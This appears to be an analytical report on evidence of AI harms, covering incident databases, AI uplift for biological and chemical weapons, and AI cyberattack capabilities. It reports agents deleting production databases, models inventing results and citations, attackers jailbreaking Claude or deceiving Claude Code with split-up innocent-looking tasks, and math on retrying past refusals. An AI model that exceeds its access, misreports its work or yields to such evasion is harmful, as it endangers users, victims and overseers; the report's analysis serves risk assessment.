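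### The case that AI mostly doesn't work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many deployed AI products don't work, and that worrying about AI that works too well skips the question of whether it works at all. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority continued a facial recognition pilot despite a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

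They say policymakers and scholars nevertheless assume that the products work. Ethics guidelines warn about criminals exploiting AI, which assumes that the tools work well enough to be useful to criminals. Researchers look for ways to trade accuracy against fairness without first checking whether the systems are accurate at all. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from each protected group but seldom check whether it can identify a good employee.

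Critics who assume that AI products work and describe them as frighteningly powerful repeat the sellers' advertising. Raji and colleagues cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for supposedly reading voters' minds, whose product turned out to be "barely better than chance" at assigning personality scores. Asking whether a product works also makes regulation simpler, because regulators can measure the answer and take a product that fails off the market without weighing its harms against its benefits. On this view, property-based frameworks need stricter enforcement of their most basic properties long before anyone extends them to cover harms from systems that work.

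Hoffmann concludes from the incident record that harm so far correlates only weakly with model capability, and that a system's context and governance matter more. Many of the harms involve single-purpose systems, such as those that score defendants or allocate hours of home care. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power would miss most of these cases.

This is sound guidance on what a welfare office should check before buying software. It also exposes a weakness in arguing that a system is dangerous because it would be terrible if it worked, without checking whether it does work. But it is incomplete as an argument that harm from working systems is a side issue.

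Raji and colleagues started with a repository of more than 800 cases and kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. This sample suits their purpose, which was to classify failures, but we can't use it to estimate what share of harms come from failures because they removed all the other cases.

Hoffmann bases the weak correlation between capability and harm on the variety of the cases, not on a calculation. Calculating it would require data on how much people use each kind of system, which the database doesn't record. A crude scoring program that courts have used for a decade has had far more chances to appear in the news than a powerful model released last month.

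A system with modest capabilities can still work as intended. A shop's shift scheduler is far less capable than a frontier model, but it may do what its owner bought it for and still leave staff with unpredictable hours. Hoffmann's evidence therefore supports the claim that harm can occur without a fault, but gives little support to the separate claim that harm grows with capability. The argument about better performance and misuse depends on the second claim, which incident counts have not established.

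Parts of the 2022 critique are also out of date. Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control over autonomous systems extremely premature, and they considered misuse of language models a credible threat that commentators had hyped. No one had then seen AI agents break into an outside company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The critique's logical point that a system has to work before it can work too well still stands, but in 2026 whether a system works depends on the task.

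### Incidents recorded in 2026

The year's new entries include many harms from systems that worked and many from faults. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026 groups 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25 and synthetic sexual images for 12. These 64 cases make up 43 per cent of the total, and in most of them somebody got the output they wanted. Another 19 concern errors in legal and other formal records, such as invented court citations, and 18 concern robots, vehicles and other physical systems. These 37 are mostly faults. The other 47 are mixed.

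Atherton, who edits the database, warns against treating such figures as measures of how often harms occur. The groups partly reflect what Atherton chose to research. Fake videos around Kosovo's elections led Atherton to search back through the local press, and judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents come from Kosovo.

AI agents have added to the counts of both misuse and malfunction. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), covering February to April, describes a group of cyber cases as "misuse rather than malfunction", including the reported use of a jailbroken Claude to steal Mexican government data. It also has a slightly larger group of cases in which agents botched ordinary work. One agent reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on something else, and another reportedly deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs. These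 are clear failures, but they also depend on capability, because few people would have given an earlier model that much access. A falling share of failures in the statistics therefore doesn't mean that the remaining failures are getting milder.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving agents. In 336 records, the agent ran on a generative model and itself took action, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involved actual harm. Most of the harm appears in reports from real use and in safety failures, while research demonstrations and security disclosures overwhelmingly show what could have gone wrong. Kumar and colleagues caution that the 24 per cent reflects what they collected and does not measure how risky agents are to deploy.

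A study's definition of failure can also determine the result in advance. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assigns a primary "failure mode" to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. The term includes the design of the interaction and choices by the institution that deployed the system, so a chatbot that behaves as its developer designed it can count as a failure. Because every incident is classified as a failure, the number of harms from working systems is necessarily zero.

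### What the counts leave out

In aviation, researchers can estimate how much a reporting system misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that found that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States reached the regulator's databases. Nobody can give a comparable figure for AI. Wei and Heim argue that independent databases lack the cooperation of industry and government, and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023 have involved an unknown developer.

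The gaps distort the proportions of different harms as well as the total. Hoffmann suspects that the press favours spectacular misuse, which would leave integration harm undercounted. Hoffmann's study excludes harms that don't occur as separate events, such as damage to education from overreliance on AI. In Atherton's August grouping, only five of the 148 incidents concern employment, pricing and profiling. Misuse can also go unnoticed, because fraudsters have reason to hide their methods and a victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

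Each entry also counts once, however much harm it describes. In one AIID incident, scammers used an AI-generated picture to ask a Florida couple to pay a vet's bill for their missing puppy. In another, Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly. A category's share of incidents can therefore differ from its share of harm, and a single very large event could outweigh everything else in the database.

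A short record is least informative about such events. Suppose that six years of records contain no pandemic that somebody started with AI help, and that the annual chance of one stayed the same throughout. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that chance would still be about 39 per cent, because even at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of six years without such a pandemic (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). If AI capability affects the chance, then it did not stay the same. Most of the incidents involve systems older than the models of 2026, and even entries added this year often describe events from years before. To learn whether current models make a weapon easier to build, researchers have to test what people can do with those models.

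## What does the evidence show about help with biological and chemical weapons?

Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest case of an AI model becoming more dangerous as it becomes more competent, because the people who most need its help are the least able to check its answers. A trained virologist can often spot and correct a bad instruction, but a novice is likely to follow a confident wrong answer, and the project fails. A model's errors therefore protect the public by accident, and this protection shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

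A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a model's advice on each step of a project is right with probability *a*, and the user catches and corrects a wrong answer with probability *c*. The step goes right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. Let an expert catch 90 per cent of mistakes and a novice 10 per cent. If the advice is right 60 per cent of the time, the expert gets all five steps of a project right in about 82 per cent of attempts and the novice in about 11 per cent. If the advice is right 95 per cent of the time, these figures rise to about 98 and 79 per cent. The calculation leaves out manual skill, equipment and materials, so it covers only the knowledge part of the barrier. The main dispute in this field is how large that part is.

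A chemistry example shows the same thing without involving a novice. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described software that proposes new medicines and predicts how toxic each would be. The software normally penalizes toxicity. As an exercise, they made it favor toxicity instead, and it proposed large numbers of molecules that it predicted to be very poisonous. They didn't make any of the molecules, and predicting that a molecule is poisonous is far from producing a weapon. But the toxicity predictor, built to help avoid harm, was just as accurate when used to find poisonous molecules, and a more accurate one would have served both purposes better.

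### Planning exercises and knowledge tests

The first public studies of what language models add to people's abilities involved only desk work. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), at the think-tank RAND, had teams plan a biological attack on paper, and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, found at most a mild gain from GPT-4. Sceptics at the time argued that people could find the same information with a search engine. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio answers that getting all the information together by asking a question is very different from searching for the pieces, which will probably fail.

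Later tests of AI models' knowledge provide stronger evidence than earlier ones. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55 and 61 per cent.

In a study by Scale AI's research division, novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28 per cent. That is higher than the experts' score but about half of what the latest models score alone. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models, but much of it probably comes from how novices use them. A novice may ask the wrong question, leave out an important detail, or overrule a correct answer.

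*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter critique of the same study, complains instead that the headline reported a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy across the biology tasks when scores rose only from 5 per cent to 17 per cent. Someone who is wrong five times out of six is still incompetent. Both descriptions are correct, but the multiplier measures how much the model added, while the final score is a better guide to whether the person could finish anything.

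None of these studies required anyone to do laboratory work. Such work also produces ambiguous results, which exam questions tend to leave out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, partly because tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss that ambiguity. But a benchmark still measures only what the model does with data, and it is harder to measure what a person does in a laboratory with the model's help.

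### A trial in a physical laboratory

The largest public test of this kind is a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

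The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a virus that doesn't cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher, and they had to work out which of the stocked materials they needed. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The trial tested the models' capability with the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, turned off.

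The main measure was completion of three core tasks. The table also shows results for one of the three, keeping human cells alive and growing. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
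| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models didn't help on the main measure. The last row would count as significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but Hong and colleagues made many comparisons, and one or two will often pass it by chance.

The results for partial progress favour the models more consistently. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models had completed the step. That group also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Because there were few successes, they then pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that help from a language model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with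 moderate harm to performance as well as a large benefit. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

As the weeks went by, participants with models came to think the models helped less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavy users of the models were no more likely to succeed at cell culture than light users.

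### What a null result can exclude

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but that doesn't show there is none. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could have swung the main result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the group with models would finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

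The trial does give strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make this kind of laboratory work easy for beginners. If they had turned most novices into capable virologists within eight weeks, Hong and colleagues would almost certainly have seen it. Their pooled estimate makes an improvement of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely.

The result is harder to apply to an actual attempt at a weapon, because the study made some things easier than they would be in a real attempt and others harder. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But the participants had only about 156 hours each and couldn't study at home or ask another person for help. A determined group might have years, and some of its members might have training.

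The largest gap in the evidence is about newer models. The most recent models in the trial came out in August 2025, when the trial was nearly over. As of early November 2026, there appears to be no published trial of novices using 2026 models in a physical laboratory. The closest substitute is a re-examination of the records from 2025.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many people took the trial as evidence for a long-standing view that the real barrier is tacit knowledge, skill that is acquired by practice and hard to write down. If so, better advice from a model won't help much. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, tested this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by examining the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

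The reanalysis focused on a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right starting materials from a list. The original analysis had recorded 56 of the 60 participants who reached this step as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them went on to complete the task, which suggested that the problem was a lack of manual skill. But the notebooks showed that many participants had ordered several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. On the new count, 27 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method, leaving 29 whose plan could have worked.

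The success rate at the hands-on stage is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, about double the 21 per cent implied by the original count. If all 60 participants had received correct advice, followed it and then done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the two groups, so it can't show how much more the models would have helped than the internet. Still, it's direct evidence that errors held people back. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

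This protection is already weakening. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in older models, and that the newer models handle badly written questions much better. The second change may matter as much as the first, because novices often write questions badly. SecureBio has long warned about this kind of risk, so a reanalysis by its own staff needs independent confirmation. But the reanalysis bases its main correction on what participants wrote in their notebooks at the time, and other researchers could check it against those notebooks.

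Sceptics also have an argument that doesn't depend on this trial. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that models help with research and planning, but argues that the remaining obstacles are physical, including materials, facilities, specialised equipment and the troubleshooting skill that comes from years of practice. Every step has to succeed, so seven steps with an even chance each give less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing, and help with one or two steps still leaves that chance very low.

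The multiplication is correct if the steps are independent and there are no second attempts, but it can also be used against the sceptics. Suppose a model raised the chance of success at a step from 50 to 70 per cent, a factor of 1.4, which is the trial's uncertain estimate for a typical task. If it did this at only one of the seven steps, the overall chance would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. At all seven, it would rise to 8.2 per cent, about ten times the original chance. The disagreement is therefore about how many of the steps a model can help with. Advice can't supply a laboratory or a restricted material, so Olvera's argument is hard to answer on those steps. The trial can't test it there because Active Site provided both.

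In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue that manual skill is a weaker barrier than it looks. They object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different abilities. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks or months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which thousands of school pupils and amateurs acquire each year.

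The trial supports them on the basic skills. Experts had expected beginners to find cell culture hard, because students traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor, but more than half of the participants who had neither a mentor nor a language model managed it. Only about 6 per cent of all participants completed the three core tasks, however, so being able to learn each basic skill doesn't mean being able to combine them. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, makes a similar point in Hindustan Times. He says that producing a deadly agent involves much more than following a recipe, and that textbooks alone don't teach people how to find out why a delicate experiment failed.

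Robots could in time replace some of the manual lab work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments that an automated laboratory carried out. The project cut the cost of making a common test protein by 40 per cent. But people chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients. Ginkgo Bioworks, which owned the laboratory, planned the work with OpenAI, so the project is weak evidence of what someone working in secret could do.

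### Stronger models and expert users

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports the company's own tests of the model and sets two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and use, a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing a new weapon of that kind.

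Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold, while admitting that it's hard to be certain. It judges that the model has not reached the second, but calls this a "much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave that version only to vetted partners and released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with extra limits on biology questions.

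The strongest evidence for the second threshold came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model expert for 16 hours. Three specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on that disease. The other three were generalists, and two of their teams outscored all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

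With only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by luck if all the teams had been equally good. That fits Anthropic's interpretation that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how large that advantage was to begin with. The number of working days people would have needed without AI is also an estimate, because nobody did the task that way.

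Other trials for the system card dealt with harmful scenarios on paper. Five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of a plan, but close examination found critical gaps in every plan. In chemistry, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reports significant uplift for the first group. A comparison group of three supports only a rough conclusion. Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

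The expert reviewers also found many errors. The model made arithmetic mistakes, invented citations and data, and produced optimistic plans that it withdrew when challenged. It presented looked-up and made-up quantities with equal confidence, so a user could tell them apart only by recalculating them. Sometimes it identified a flaw in a request and carried it out anyway. According to Anthropic, some of the mistakes would have been catastrophic for the project if nobody had checked them.

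Anthropic placed the model below the second threshold in large part because of these weaknesses. A developer following any property-based framework would also be expected to fix them, and fixing them would help someone developing a weapon as well as ordinary scientists. Anthropic expects that better tools and prompting could already reduce some of the errors, including the invented citations.

For now, expertise helps people get more out of a model. Anthropic found that the model's scientific help increased with the user's knowledge and skill at prompting. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test by the company Gamow Labs, suggests one reason. It gave five AI agents the records from 20 real research projects, each cut off where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the best agent met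 about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. A one-sentence hint often revealed that they had the relevant knowledge. An expert can supply such a hint, which a novice wouldn't know was needed.

Novices benefit when the model stops making mistakes, because they can't catch the mistakes themselves. Experts can already work around the mistakes, but they benefit from speed and from knowledge outside their own field. Hong and colleagues studied only novices, so their null result is almost no evidence about trained people, who are fewer but start much closer to success.

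### Precautions without proof

Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added safeguards in 2025, before any trial had shown that a model helped a novice in a laboratory. They acted because tests couldn't rule out uplift, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Anthropic almost says this explicitly about Mythos 5, which it would place above the first threshold unless compelling evidence pointed the other way.

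The argument for adding safeguards before the evidence is conclusive is that unnecessary ones deprive some researchers of useful answers, but the developer can relax them later, whereas no one can reverse an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

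A good objection to the rule is that almost no affordable study could satisfy it. Small trials give wide ranges of uncertainty, which nearly always include some worrying effect. Even the 2025 trial, in which the models' results were disappointing, couldn't rule out a 2.6-fold improvement per task. Hong and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on how much help to a novice would count as meaningful. Until developers say what size of effect they're trying to exclude, they can easily introduce a precaution of this sort but will find it hard to withdraw.

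The risk also depends on how many people would use the help. As Transformer notes, nobody has yet carried out a biological attack enabled by AI, and successful attacks of any kind are extremely rare. David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, argues that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and that those who do seldom have the skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that few people now have both the motive and the skill, but argues that a tool that supplies the skill would remove the main obstacle for those who have the motive. The trials can't settle this disagreement because they measure only uplift, which is one part of a risk estimate.

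Gathering better evidence on uplift itself is feasible. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. Some leading biology benchmarks cost a similar amount. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. At the same cost per participant, that trial would cost roughly $6 million. Time is a harder constraint than money, since Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and by then the developers were selling newer models.

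## What does the evidence show about cyberattack?

Unlike a biological weapon, a cyberattack needs little more than a computer and a network connection, so a capable model can carry out much of the attack itself. Researchers can test this by putting a model on a practice network and watching how far it gets. The evidence is therefore more direct than it is for biological weapons, though much of it comes from the companies that sell the models.

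### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use to do harm, such as a bug in an online shop that lets one customer open another's account. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a repair. A security auditor and a thief both look for flaws by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. Their work differs only afterwards, when the auditor writes a patch and the thief writes an exploit. Tests that count the flaws a model finds, or measure how well it understands code, therefore give the same score whether an auditor or a thief is using the model.

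Exploiting vulnerabilities looks easier to separate from defensive work than finding them, because an exploit seems to serve only the attacker. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recall that Anthropic had recently described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Given flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Defenders had benefited from models that could repair software but rarely attack it, and they lost that advantage with the next model.

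Defenders need exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is not a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as dual use with frequent harmless purposes, and exploit development as high-risk dual use, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Mythos Preview's system card. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model may mistake legitimate work for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

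Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for hacking skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They say the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. The word "explicitly" leaves open whether the general training included security exercises, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

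Some independent evidence supports this explanation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled about every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. It calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software engineering in general. The two rates would be less likely to be so close if skill at attack came mainly from special training. But developers may have worked hard on both skills, so the similarity is only suggestive.

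### Attacks on simulated networks

In many of AISI's tests, a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tests before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each test covers particular skills in isolation, while a real attack combines many.

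To test models in conditions closer to a real attack, AISI built a cyber range, which is a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10.

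The rise from three to six is weak evidence on its own, because each checkpoint had only ten attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Success on the second range makes a real improvement more likely.

As in the earlier ten-step example, a small gain in reliability at each step produces a large gain in completed attacks. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completes three attempts in ten would succeed at about 96.3 per cent of steps, and one that completes six in ten would succeed at about 98.4 per cent. A test of single steps would then show a gain of about two percentage points, while the number of completed attacks doubled. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

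AISI also measures time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models can complete, counted in experts' working time. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon for 80 per cent success on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend.

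These estimates are rough. AISI has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks can't show where it would begin to fail. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. This limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do.

A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, involving ten security professionals, found that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

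The ranges are easier to attack than most real targets. AISI gives the model a starting position inside a network that has no active defenders and lacks many of the usual defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model was still improving when it reached the ranges' limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might get further.

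These skills also spread beyond the companies that first develop them. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models on cyber tasks by less than they had in 2025. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't have to get past a developer's monitoring.

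### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI has tested its models against better-protected targets. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them across many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

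OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first time the company had given a model that designation.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of exploit development. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser, one with extra layers of protection, and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

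The software in these tests was well protected, so they address part of what AISI's ranges leave out. They don't show how Astra would fare against a security team that monitors the network and can respond. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, supervised the tests and judged the results. A Critical label can serve as an advertisement, but it also worked against OpenAI's interests, since the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

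The benchmark results are for Astra with special access for security work. For ordinary users, OpenAI relies partly on the model's refusals. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Refusals therefore improved along with cyber skill. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance may be lower because OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

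### Are the claims overstated?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics suspected it of exaggerating the danger of its own product. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in June 2026 and found that it supported Anthropic's claim much more strongly for exploiting software flaws than for finding them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some early doubts arose because people compared GPT-5.5 with a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview.

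The main evidence on finding flaws is a jump in the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending rose at the same time, and a bigger search finds more flaws even with the same model. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) set up with large technology companies to secure important software, included up to $100 million of credits for using the model. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

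The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was notably better than the earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so finding little there could mean either that the model is only modestly better or that few flaws remain.

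Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities are more than hype, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The second point is a fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but it is not very reassuring. If older and smaller models can find many of the same flaws, much of the danger remains even when one model is kept off the market.

### Attacks on real targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. It believes the Chinese state sponsors the group responsible. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. It estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical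 work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, sometimes deciding in minutes after the model had worked for hours.

The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools made for security testing. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and gave it pieces of the attack that looked innocent on their own. The deception was plausible because an authorised security test involves many of the same tasks.

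Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented results, so the attackers had to check everything it told them. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The model's unreliability gave potential victims some protection, as with novices in biology.

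Anthropic doesn't name the victims and can see only how its own model was used. It also doesn't compare the campaign with what the same group could have done without AI. The group was well funded and professionally organised, so the model may have added more speed and scale than new ability. Added speed and scale would still matter because the group could reach more organisations, but the campaign isn't evidence that AI enabled beginners to carry out espionage.

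Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, provides more evidence about less skilled attackers. It describes hacktivists and criminals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to keep their malicious software ahead of security products.

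Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical of misuse. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic likewise found that technical skill no longer separated the more dangerous users from the rest, but the ability to coordinate AI agents did. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models. All the cyberattacks it describes used less powerful, more widely available models.

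Google has since reported attacks with even less human involvement. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that Google's analysts found on an exposed server in the third quarter or early autumn of 2026. The system studied newly released patches to learn what they fixed, then wrote and launched exploits with no person involved. Google says it had not seen this before. The server also held stolen data and tools for ordinary break-ins, so the data doesn't prove that the automated attacks succeeded.

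The FBI issued a similar warning in November 2026, saying that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing, since at least August. According to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which extends the warning to all organisations.

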